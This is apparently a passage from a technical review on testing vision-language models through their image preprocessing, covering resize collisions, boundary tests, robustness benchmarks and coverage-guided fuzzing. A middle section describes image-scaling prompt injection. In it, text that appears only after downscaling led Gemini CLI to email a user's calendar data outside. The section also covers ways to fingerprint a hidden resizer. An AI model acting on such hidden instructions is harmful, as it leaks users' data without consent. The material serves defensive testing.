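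AliasForge checks for a collision by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the image processor outputs, including the shapes of the arrays. A pair of images counts as certified if the fingerprints match. The arrays must be identical, because any difference could in principle let some model tell the images apart. The certificate applies only to the exact pixels tested, so the pair needs a new check if an app recompresses the images as JPEGs before they reach the processor.

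All 15 pairs built for Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed this check, as did all 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM. All 20 pairs for VisualPRM-8B, a model that judges steps of reasoning, also passed, even though its preprocessing uses tiling, so the pattern had to vanish both in the nine tiles, shrunk 2×, and in the small copy of the whole picture, shrunk 6×.

For 18 of the Qwen and LLaVA pairs, the researchers compared the scores from which the model chooses its answer. The two images in each pair produced exactly the same scores. In 18 control pairs, the researchers changed the same parts of the picture by the same amounts but used patterns that don't cancel. The scores differed in all 18.

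The Qwen2.5-VL collisions appear only when the operator lowers the default pixel limit, for example to save tokens, and the software has to halve the image. By default, the model accepts an image of 896 by 896 pixels at full size, so nothing is lost.

The researchers also tried a more obvious way to find collisions, solving the same equations with ordinary decimal numbers and rounding the solutions to whole pixel values. None of the 72 candidates they tried, at reductions from 1.41× to 8×, produced a collision. About 1% of the 602,112 output values still differed, or roughly 6,000 per image. A fuzzer didn't generate these candidates, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a fuzzer would do. But it shows that a search can come close to a collision and still miss it, even at ratios where analysis of the code finds one. A failed search also can't prove that no pattern exists, while the lattice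 test sometimes can for this construction. For a component as small and regular as a resizer, a tester should read the arithmetic before generating images at random.

Ordinary photographs and diagrams gave much weaker results. The researchers took 200 images from existing benchmarks. None had an original size that the model's software would reduce by a whole-number ratio, so they resized all 200 to 896 by 896 pixels. Full-width bands failed on every image because some pixels were already too light or too dark to change by the required amount. Shorter marks on selected rows produced 48 certified pairs, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Padding the images instead of resizing them produced 13 pairs, with legible marks in 5.

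These pairs show that preprocessing can make an error unavoidable, but not how often this happens in normal use. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried to predict from the preprocessed array when a model should look again or reason for longer. On 1,280 reasoning steps from existing benchmarks, a perfect choice at each step would have raised average correctness by 5.8 percentage points over always accepting the first verdict. Their method gained 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero.

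### Images that change when they shrink

AliasForge reverses the older image-scaling attack, in which the large picture looks harmless but the small copy shows something else. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated that attack with a 672-pixel-wide picture of a sheep that became a wolf when software reduced its width to 224 pixels. They also hid a sheep in 935 pictures of other things and tested them on commercial services. Those from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent labelled every picture as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60% as a sheep with over 90% confidence.

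The attack relies on aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart create a false pattern. If a picture consists of alternating black and white columns and a program keeps every second column, the result is entirely black or entirely white. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, trace the problem to resizers whose windows are narrower than the distance between them. For a window σ pixels wide that moves β pixels at a time in each direction, the share of the picture that affects the result is at most

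(σ / β)²

When an image is shrunk eightfold along each side using a window 2 pixels wide and 2 pixels high, the small image depends on only one in 16 of the original pixels. Someone who changes those pixels can control what the small image shows, while the other 15 in every 16 preserve the appearance of the large one.

The choice of library therefore affects how well an attack can be hidden. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the same window width at every reduction for their usual filters, while Pillow widened it for larger reductions in all but its simplest method. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. At reductions above 5×, most participants missed the hidden picture in images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. Participants always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters, because the attack had to change so much of the large picture.

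One defence is area scaling, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight. Attackers who adapted to it could still make a neural network recognise the hidden picture, but only by visibly overwriting the original. Another defence replaces each pixel that the resizer will sample with the median of its neighbours. This restored the network's original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attack images.

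AliasForge's collisions still occur despite the wide window and equal weighting. At the whole-number ratios that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, area scaling is the same as the box filter, where +k and −k cancel. Averaging prevents a few pixels from dominating the result, but it also discards the differences between the values being averaged.

Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind the defences, said in a TU Braunschweig announcement (2020) that nobody had reported a real attack by August 2020. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, warned that the default settings of some common systems were vulnerable. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a 2022 conference paper, found most of the defences ineffective when the attacker exploited weaknesses in the resizer and the neural network together. Detection looked more promising in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine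 Learning*, where Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) could reliably spot attacks that replaced the whole downscaled image, even if the attacker knew about the detector.

VLMs made the attack more dangerous because they can read hidden text and act on it. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published tests of production systems, including one in which a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Shrinking the picture revealed instructions, and the assistant emailed the user's calendar data to an outside address. This required the assistant to be configured to use connected services without asking for confirmation. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, displayed the large picture while the model received the small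 one.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a system must shrink an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. The recommendation the company emphasizes most is that text inside an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's approval. This also protects against text hidden in ways that don't involve resizing.

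Attackers have since added feedback, much as fuzzers did. *Chameleon* (2025) describes an attack that repeatedly revises an image based on the target model's replies. It reports success in 84.5% of cases across different reductions in image size, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't revise the image.

A tester can look for hidden content without knowing the resizer's code. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) has a model describe each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64. An attack counts as successful if the hidden message appears only in the second description. A fuzzer could use a similar metamorphic relation, since shrinking a picture seldom adds readable detail. The comparison covers only the model's descriptions, so a person might still notice the message in the large picture.

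### Identifying the resizer from outside

To try image sizes on either side of a threshold, a tester has to know where the threshold is. Developers of open models publish their preprocessing code, but companies that sell access to closed models often don't. Testers can still infer some of the preprocessing from the model's answers.

Xiao and colleagues inferred services' resizing settings by trial and error. They considered 100 possible input sizes, two libraries and three filters, or 600 combinations. Each test image contained four hidden animals, each of which would appear under only one combination, so 150 images covered them all. The label a service returned indicated which combination it used. They inferred an input size of 256 by 256 pixels for Baidu's service and 227 by 227 for Microsoft's. Trail of Bits instead used checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which different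 resizers blur and distort in recognisable ways.

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, used counting errors to work out the patch size of VLMs. They drew six-by-six grids of coloured squares and asked each model how many squares there were along a side. When the width of a square is a multiple of the patch width, every patch contains a single colour and all the edges fall between patches, so the model loses its best cue for counting. As they varied the width of the squares, accuracy dropped at regular intervals, and the interval gave the patch size.

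Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy fell at widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which matches its published patch size of 16. The same test gave patch sizes of 14 for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini, but nobody outside the companies can check those figures against the code.

GPT-4o showed no regular drops at first, which suggested that it resized every picture to a fixed size. The researchers therefore placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas. If the model shrinks or enlarges a canvas of width L to a fixed width S and uses patches of width P, the drops should be

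T = P × L / S

pixels apart. On a canvas 448 pixels wide they were 14 apart, so S had to be 32 times P. Wider canvases gave the same ratio, but this left several possible sizes. To choose between them, the researchers resized test images to each candidate size before sending them. An image that already has the right size should go through the model's own resizer unchanged, so the answer should match the answer to the original more often. A width of 512 beat each of the three alternatives by about three to one, which implies patches of 16 pixels.

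A full run took about 48,000 queries per configuration. Hu and colleagues could see the effect with about a sixth as many, for $10 to $50. The method may give no answer if a service chooses crops based on the image's content or randomly varies the size.

The counting errors are useful test results in themselves, because the program that draws the grid also provides the correct count. Unlike errors on AliasForge's pairs, they are errors a better model could avoid, because the colours of neighbouring patches still reach the encoder.

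A tester who knows the patch size and input size can choose good boundary tests. Certifying a collision also requires the resizer's code, because AliasForge accepts its reconstruction of a resizer only if it matches the real one bit for bit.

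## One-pixel size changes that change the answer

Programmers often put a threshold in slightly the wrong place, and boundary value analysis is the standard way to look for such mistakes. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) uses the example of a login field that accepts names of 6 to 15 characters. The possible lengths form three partitions, or ranges within which the program should behave the same way: 0 to 5 is too short, 6 to 15 is valid, and 16 or more is too long. The tester tries the lengths at the edges, which are 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. A stricter version also tries their neighbours, such as 4 and 7.

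Suppose a programmer means to write "length ≤ 5" or "length < 6" to detect names that are too short, but picks the wrong comparison sign. Testing lengths of 5 and 6 exposes eight of the ten possible mistakes. It misses "length = 5", which fails only at 4 or below, and "length ≠ 6", which fails only at 7 or above.

Image sizes also fall into partitions. Qwen3-VL rounds each side of an image to the nearest multiple of 32 pixels, and *Dynamic Resolution Routing for Efficient Egocentric Grounding* (2026) gives the same rule for Qwen2.5-VL with multiples of 28. For a picture 750 pixels wide, like the phone photograph, one of Qwen3-VL's rounding thresholds is between heights of 1,007 and 1,008 pixels.

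| Height received | Height after resizing | Grid of visual tokens | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 | 992 | 31 × 23 | 713 |
| 1,007 | 992 | 31 × 23 | 713 |
| 1,008 | 1,024 | 32 × 23 | 736 |
| 1,009 | 1,024 | 32 × 23 | 736 |

A height of 1,008 is exactly 31.5 times 32, so the result depends on how the software rounds halves. Python rounds them to the nearest even number, which gives 32 rows at 1,008 but 30 rows at 976, which is 30.5 times 32. The same code in a language that rounds halves up would also give 32 rows at 1,008, but 31 at 976. If a serving engine counted tokens with one rule and built the array with the other, it would have the kind of mismatch that stopped vLLM on the one-pixel image. A test would reveal the mismatch only at a height where the two rules differ, such as 976.

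Adding one row of pixels to an image of random height crosses one of these thresholds about once in 32 tries, but a tester who has read the code can choose a height where the extra row always crosses one.

A question about a photograph has the same correct answer at 1,007 and 1,008 pixels, unlike the login example, where the correct response changes between 5 and 6 characters. A one-pixel resize is therefore an answer-preserving mutation, and the tester can compare the model's two answers directly.

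Tiling is harder to test because the layout often depends on both height and width, and Hamburg and Roman warn that the basic method doesn't readily extend to several variables at once. Testers can simply hold one side fixed and vary the other. The thresholds in closed models may be unknown, but *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes finding candidates by searching for neighbouring inputs that produce very different outputs. Token counts can also help locate them. According to *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), GPT-5.6 divides images into 32-pixel patches and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into 28-pixel patches, so their token counts change with image size. Gemini 4 uses about 1,091 tokens at every size, so its count doesn't help.

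Boundary tests aren't always worth the effort. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared partition-based tests with random sampling and found that partitions added little unless testers drew them narrowly around expected failures. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) still found the experimental evidence unclear. For VLMs, it would be useful to test whether a one-pixel size change causes more errors at a threshold than elsewhere.

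### Comparing changes at and away from a threshold

To make that comparison, Lin and colleagues created two pairs of images for each picture and question. The images in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width. In the crossing pair, the extra pixel switched the model to a different tiling or token grid. The control images were close in size to the crossing pair, but both used the same layout, which matched one of the two in the crossing pair. For the phone photograph, heights of 1,007 and 1,008 pixels would form a crossing pair, and heights of 1,006 and 1,007 would form a control pair.

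They scored every answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then computed the correctness-flip rate (CFR) for N pairs:

CFR = (1 / N) × Σ |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores for the two images in a pair, so a pair adds 1 to the sum if exactly one answer is correct. The result of interest is the excess at thresholds:

Δ = CFR of crossing pairs − CFR of control pairs

In an invented test of 200 questions, 12 answers on the crossing pairs go from right to wrong when the image grows by one pixel, and 10 go from wrong to right. The CFR is 22/200, or 11%. If 10 of the 200 control pairs flip, their CFR is 5% and Δ is 6 percentage points. Accuracy on the crossing pairs falls by 2/200, or one percentage point, because the 10 gains offset 10 of the 12 losses.

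Real flips cancel in the same way. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B on slightly shifted pictures. The shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss most of these changes. The CFR misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

Lin and colleagues tested seven models on four benchmarks. VQAv2 has questions about ordinary photographs, TextVQA about text in photographs, DocVQA about scanned documents and ChartQA about charts. The figures below are the excess flip rates in percentage points.

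| Model | VQAv2 | TextVQA | DocVQA | ChartQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.37 | 4.69 | 6.25 | 2.73 | 3.76 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.21 | 8.70 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 4.06 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 3.12 | 4.30 | 7.81 | 4.30 | 4.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.47 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 7.42 | 5.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.52 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 3.52 | 5.27 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.91 | 6.84 | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.52 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.26 | 10.87 | 16.67 | 9.09 | 10.47 |

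The excess averages 5.59 points and is positive in 27 of the 28 combinations. It is largest on the two benchmarks that test reading text in photographs and documents, where it averages 6.62 and 7.32 points, compared with 3.84 for ordinary photographs.

The InternVL figures are much less certain than the others. Lin and colleagues had 256 or 512 questions per benchmark for the other five models, but only 95, 46, 30 and 22 questions on the four benchmarks for each InternVL model. The largest figure in the table, 16.67 points, is a difference of five questions out of 30. The mean gives every model equal weight, so these small samples count as much as the large ones. Without the two InternVL models, the mean falls to about 4.9 points. Of the remaining 20 combinations of model and benchmark, 17 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, before adjusting for multiple comparisons. The InternVL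 results therefore affect the size of the excess but don't account for all of it.

The two images in a crossing pair still differ slightly in their pixels as well as in their layouts. To separate the two effects, the researchers took four of the models and ran both images of each pair under both layouts, which gave four answers per question. They could then change the layout for a fixed image, or the image for a fixed layout. In all four models, changing the layout caused more flips than changing the image did, by 3.56 to 7.93 points.

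"Layout" here covers several processing choices that change together. When Qwen3-VL switches from 31 token rows to 32, it also resizes the picture to 1,024 pixels instead of 992, which changes nearly every pixel value that reaches the encoder. The experiment shows the combined effect of these choices, but not how much of it comes from the token grid alone.

Forcing both images into the same layout reduced disagreement between the answers by 3.3 to 9.0 points, but it didn't always improve accuracy. MiniCPM-V-4.5 gained 3.0 points in accuracy with the larger of its two layouts but used 37.6% more visual tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B lost a little accuracy with either layout.

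### Text the model can read but doesn't use

The errors may occur because the new layout blurs or splits text that the model needs. Lin and colleagues tested this on 300 errors from the same four models. They chose cases where only one image in a crossing pair led to a correct answer and where changing the layout alone fixed the error. They then kept the visual tokens that had produced the wrong answer and asked the model to read out part of the picture. They described the field or its location where necessary, but didn't supply the answer.

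The model transcribed the needed text completely in 178 of the 300 cases (59.3%). For these errors, the information had survived preprocessing and the vision encoder, whereas no prompt can help with AliasForge's pairs. The other 122 cases are harder to interpret because a failed transcription could mean that the text was unreadable or that the prompt was not good enough.

In a further experiment, the researchers examined how LLaVA-NeXT used the text. They blocked the language model's access to the visual tokens covering the relevant part of the picture. As a control, they subtracted the effect of blocking the same number of tokens elsewhere.

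| Task | Layout that gave a correct answer | Layout that gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question: answer changed | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Guided reading: transcription failed | 71.8% | 74.4% |

The answer to the original question depended much less on the relevant part of the picture under the layout that led to errors. Guided reading depended on that part about equally under both layouts. This suggests that the layout affected how well the question directed the model to the right place, at least in LLaVA-NeXT, the only model in this experiment.

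Lin and colleagues then tried to correct the 178 errors with readable text, adding more help at each step.

| Help added | Errors corrected so far |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to check its answer | 33 (18.5%) |
| Point to the annotated field or location | 65 (36.5%) |
| Have the model transcribe or describe the picture before answering | 147 (82.6%) |
| Select the best transcription or the relevant excerpts | 173 (97.2%) |

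The final figure overstates what an automatic fix could do. Some of the help came from annotations that marked the relevant field, and the last step used the correct field values to choose among the model's transcriptions. A deployed system would have neither the annotations nor the correct values. The count also treats an error as corrected if any of the methods worked, but a real system would have to choose one answer without knowing which was right.

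The 173 corrected errors are 57.7% of the original 300. Checking the answer, the simplest form of help, corrected 33 of the 300, or 11%. Since every case began as an error, the experiment can't measure how often the same help would spoil a correct answer. Lin and colleagues describe reliable automatic recovery as an unsolved problem.

### Fixed sets of distortions

Most robustness tests for VLMs apply the same fixed list of changes to every model. This makes models easy to compare, but the list doesn't adapt to each model's thresholds as a fuzzer could. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) includes 20 corruptions, most at five levels of severity. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, study distortions in tasks that require reasoning about text in images.

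*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses a larger set of distortions. It applies 42 at low, middle and high severity and seven more, such as flips, that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The drop for each setting is the model's accuracy on the original images minus its accuracy on the distorted ones. The ICML 2026 version covers 15 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini, and also reports a maximum drop of 34 points.

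Some distortions that look severe do almost no harm. The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, for two model families on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding.

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
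| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

JPEG compression at a quality of 20 out of 100 leaves visible blocks in a picture but lowers these models' scores by less than a point. Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowers scores by 7 to 10 points at its lowest severity setting and by less at its highest. The setting changes only the strength of the blur, so higher levels may smooth over some of the scrambling.

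Saxena and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because the vision encoder learned from patches with ordinary edges and textures. Warping or resampling the picture changes those edges and textures, while darkening or compressing it mostly leaves shapes in place. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

The evidence for a general weakness to resampling and geometric changes is also fairly narrow, because upsampling, elastic warping and zoom blur cause most of the worst results. Rotation by up to 30 degrees isn't among the five most harmful distortions for any of the nine main models on MMBench, at any severity. Some colour changes are harmful too, and inverting the colours lowers scores by 10.1 points on average. Turning the picture upside down lowers scores by 10.3 points, but part of that drop may be legitimate, because the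 benchmark keeps the original answer even if the question asks what is above something else.

The severity levels also do not share a common scale. "High" means a factor of six for upsampling and a quality of 20 for JPEG compression, and different choices could change the ranking. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models Across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (2024) found that Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values) was the most harmful distortion in its tests of earlier models.

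The drop in accuracy also depends on the questions. Removing the image lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on average with distorted MMMU-Pro images than with the originals. A small drop can therefore be a poor sign of robustness, because a model that makes little use of the image loses little accuracy when the image is distorted.

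### Fixed sets of image sizes

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied only image size. They took 1,200 questions about large images and shrank each image to 12 sizes, with the longer side measuring from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112, for a total of 14,400 tests. The eight models they tested, two closed (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and six open, are now old. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 36.2% at the smallest size to 59.9% at the largest, and GPT-4o's rose from 42.3% to 56.7%.

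*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on one measure fell to 8.68%, while GPT-4.1's results barely changed.

To measure stability, Li and colleagues add up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

ACE = Σ |accuracy at next size − accuracy at this size|

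Qwen2.5-VL has the highest absolute continuous error (ACE), 0.299, described in the paper as the greatest fluctuation. But its accuracy rose by 0.237 between the smallest and largest sizes, and a steady rise of that amount would itself produce an ACE of 0.237. The remaining 0.062 comes from accuracy falling and recovering along the way. MiniCPM-o-2.6 has an ACE of 0.222 even though its accuracy increased at every step. ACE therefore mixes instability with the expected gain in accuracy from more image detail.

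That benefit depends on the task. From the smallest size to the largest, a straight line fitted to the results rises about 46 points for reading text and about 2 points for recognising the general content of a scene.

Li and colleagues also enlarged images of 448 pixels without adding information, by putting a blank border around them. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.0% at 672 pixels, then fell to 52.5% at 1,344. These differences are small, but they are consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that layout can affect an answer even when the picture's content doesn't change. Enlarging the same images to 896 pixels with a super-resolution model, which fills in plausible detail, raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Enlarging a picture can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the method and the amount of enlargement.

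The 12 sizes in Res-Bench are too far apart to isolate the effect of a single threshold. All are multiples of 112, and therefore of 28, so the longer side always fits Qwen2.5-VL's grid exactly and is as far as possible from a rounding threshold. Qwen3-VL rounds to multiples of 32, and six of the 12 sizes fall exactly on its thresholds, halfway between two grid sizes. A suite that avoids one model's thresholds can hit another's by accident, so a tester comparing models at their thresholds needs a separate list of sizes for each.

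## Neuron coverage as a guide to testing

A fuzzer could adapt its images to each model, instead of working through a fixed list, if it had a signal showing which mutations produced something new. Code coverage can't provide that signal, because a network runs nearly the same code on different images of the same size. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *DeepXplore* by running ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks. The ten inputs covered all of the Python code in every network, and in most a single input was enough.

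Researchers have therefore turned to activations, the numbers that a network's neurons output for a given input. Since 2017 they have proposed more than a dozen ways to decide whether a set of activations is new.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage as

neuron coverage = neurons with output above t for at least one test input / all neurons

where t is a threshold chosen by the tester. (The formula printed in their paper requires the output to exceed t for every input, but their text and experiments use "at least one".)

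With the activation threshold t set to 0.75, ten random inputs covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in three small networks that read handwritten digits. In three large networks that classify ImageNet photographs, they covered 0.3% to 1.5%. Neuron coverage could therefore still increase after code coverage had reached its maximum.

Which neurons an image activates also depends partly on what the image shows. In LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46.

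DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, also needed a test oracle. They compared the outputs of several networks trained for the same task, so nobody had to label the new images. If three networks agree that a photograph shows a car, and one changes its answer after a small change in lighting, at least one of them is now probably wrong. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which network is wrong.

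DeepXplore searches for disagreements and for new active neurons at the same time. It starts with a seed x that every network assigns to the same class, c. It picks one network, j, to push away from that answer, and a neuron, n, that no input has activated yet. It then changes x to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

The sum covers every network k except j, F(x)[c] is the probability a network gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The weight λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes network j away from the others, and λ₂ sets how much activating neuron n counts.

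Because each term changes smoothly with the pixels, DeepXplore can calculate which small change to the image raises the total fastest. It makes that change and repeats the process until the networks disagree. To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as lightening or darkening the whole picture or covering part of it with a rectangle. In one result, a driving network correctly turned left in the original scene but steered right, into a guardrail, when the scene was slightly darker.

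DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks, using 2,000 seeds per run. It took about a second per disagreement on a laptop. Its images covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to make a network fail.

These totals don't show how much neuron coverage contributed, because the search also optimized directly for disagreement. A separate experiment on handwritten digits compared runs with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1).

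| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Average change to the seed, off → on | Disagreements, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept this reduction because the images became more diverse, and many disagreements can share one cause. But they measured diversity by adding up the pixel differences between each new image and its seed. That sum measures how much the images changed, which is weak evidence that they exposed more kinds of error.

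### Ranges and boundaries

Neuron coverage treats an output just above the threshold the same as one ten times higher. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed finer measures based on the range of outputs each neuron produces on the training data.

For k-multisection coverage, they divide each neuron's range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached, summed over all neurons / (k × number of neurons)

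Outputs outside the range fall in what they call corner-case regions. Each neuron has one below its range and one above, so

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed below low + neurons pushed above high) / (2 × number of neurons)

A related measure, strong activation coverage, counts only the upper region. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have ranked among the k most active in their layer for at least one input, and the top-k pattern count is the number of different combinations of such neurons.

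Ma and colleagues tested these measures on three networks that classify digits and two that classify ImageNet images, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They measured each network's coverage on ordinary test images, then added an equal number of adversarial images. The figures below are for ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons, under three attacks. FGSM changes the pixels in a single step, BIM takes many small steps, and CW searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

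| Test images | Multisection coverage, k = 10,000 | Boundary coverage | Top-1 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary | 22.8% | 4.1% | 4,999 |
| Ordinary + FGSM | 29.3% | 6.9% | 9,998 |
| Ordinary + BIM | 29.6% | 11.5% | 9,998 |
| Ordinary + CW | 29.4% | 4.7% | 9,948 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. Their experiment makes this hard to judge because adding images can never lower any of these measures. Each image reaches only one section per neuron, so 5,000 images could cover at most half of each neuron's 10,000 sections. Doubling the number of images removed that limit. A fairer comparison would have added another 5,000 ordinary images.

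The pattern count is too easy to increase, since 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns. A fuzzer guided by it would keep almost every image, much as it would with no guide. Boundary coverage is more selective, but it responded strongly to the BIM attack and hardly at all to CW, although both aim to cause errors.

### Distance from stored activations

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, wanted a measure that was cheap, worked on any type of network and was hard to exhaust. Their fuzzer, TensorFuzz, stores the activations of the inputs it keeps. For each mutated input, it finds the nearest stored set of activations and measures the distance to it:

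distance = √ Σ (new activation − stored activation)²

If the distance is greater than a chosen limit, L, TensorFuzz treats the input as new and adds it to the corpus. It uses an approximate search to save time. Tracking only the network's final scores or the layer just before them is often enough.

This can conflict with neuron coverage. For example, suppose a fuzzer tries three inputs in order on a layer of four neurons, with t = 0.5 for neuron coverage and L = 0.5 for distance.

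| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Input A activates neuron 1 of 4, which gives a neuron coverage of 25%. Input B also activates neuron 2 and raises coverage to 50%, so it counts as new. Input C does not count as new because it activates only neuron 2, which B has already covered.

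Measuring distance gives the opposite result. TensorFuzz would discard B, which is only 0.10 from A, and keep C, which is √(0.80² + 0.45²) = 0.92 from A. Neuron coverage counts B because a tiny change happened to cross the threshold, but doesn't count C, which changed the layer far more. The distance rule also depends on an arbitrary limit. With L = 0.05 it would keep both inputs, and with L = 1 it would discard both.

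Odena and Goodfellow first used TensorFuzz to look for NaN values, which are as easy to detect automatically as a crash. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset produced a NaN. TensorFuzz found an input that produced one in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

The TensorFuzz researchers next looked for errors caused by quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A 32-bit digit classifier and its 16-bit copy gave the same answers on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then mutated test images, moving no pixel more than 0.4 from its original value, and found disagreements between the two versions for 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. If the pixels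 ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.4 is a large change, but the researchers judged that nearly all such images would still show a clear digit.

Coverage helped less consistently on a small text model. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten banned words and random search got one, but both methods made it repeat words. A later version of *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) also found broken loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training) in popular code on GitHub.

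DeepHunter, first described in *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), lets the tester choose between several coverage measures, including DeepGauge's. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that the tool achieved higher coverage than TensorFuzz and found more defects, of more diverse kinds. On MobileNet, a network for phones, it found four times as many quantisation defects when boundary regions guided it.

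DeepHunter also limits how much a mutation can change an image. In the settings a later study borrowed, an image is valid if fewer than 20% of its pixels have changed, or if no pixel has changed by 102 or more on a 0 to 255 scale. This limit is reasonable for a picture of a cat, but a mutation could erase every word on a sparsely printed form and the image would still count as valid.

### Surprise compared with the training data

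In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that counting neurons gives little information about any single input. They proposed scoring each input by how unusual its activations are compared with those from the training data. They defined this score, called surprise adequacy, in two ways.

Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training data fills the area around the new input's activations:

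LSA(x) = −log [ (1 / |T|) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) ]

Here a(x) is the list of activations for the new input, the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ in the set T, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when a(x) and a(xᵢ) match. An input with few close matches in T has a low density and therefore a high surprise.

Distance-based surprise works only for classifiers. It finds the training input nearest to x among those the network puts in the same class, then the nearest input to that one in any other class:

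DSA(x) = distance from x to its nearest neighbour in the same class / distance from that neighbour to the nearest input in another class

Suppose the four-neuron layer belongs to a network trained on only two pictures, a cat (A) and a dog (C). If the network labels B a cat, the DSA is 0.10 / 0.92, or 0.11. If it labels B a dog, the DSA is 0.87 / 0.92, or 0.95. The same activations are far more surprising with the second label because they are far from those of C, the only dog in the training data.

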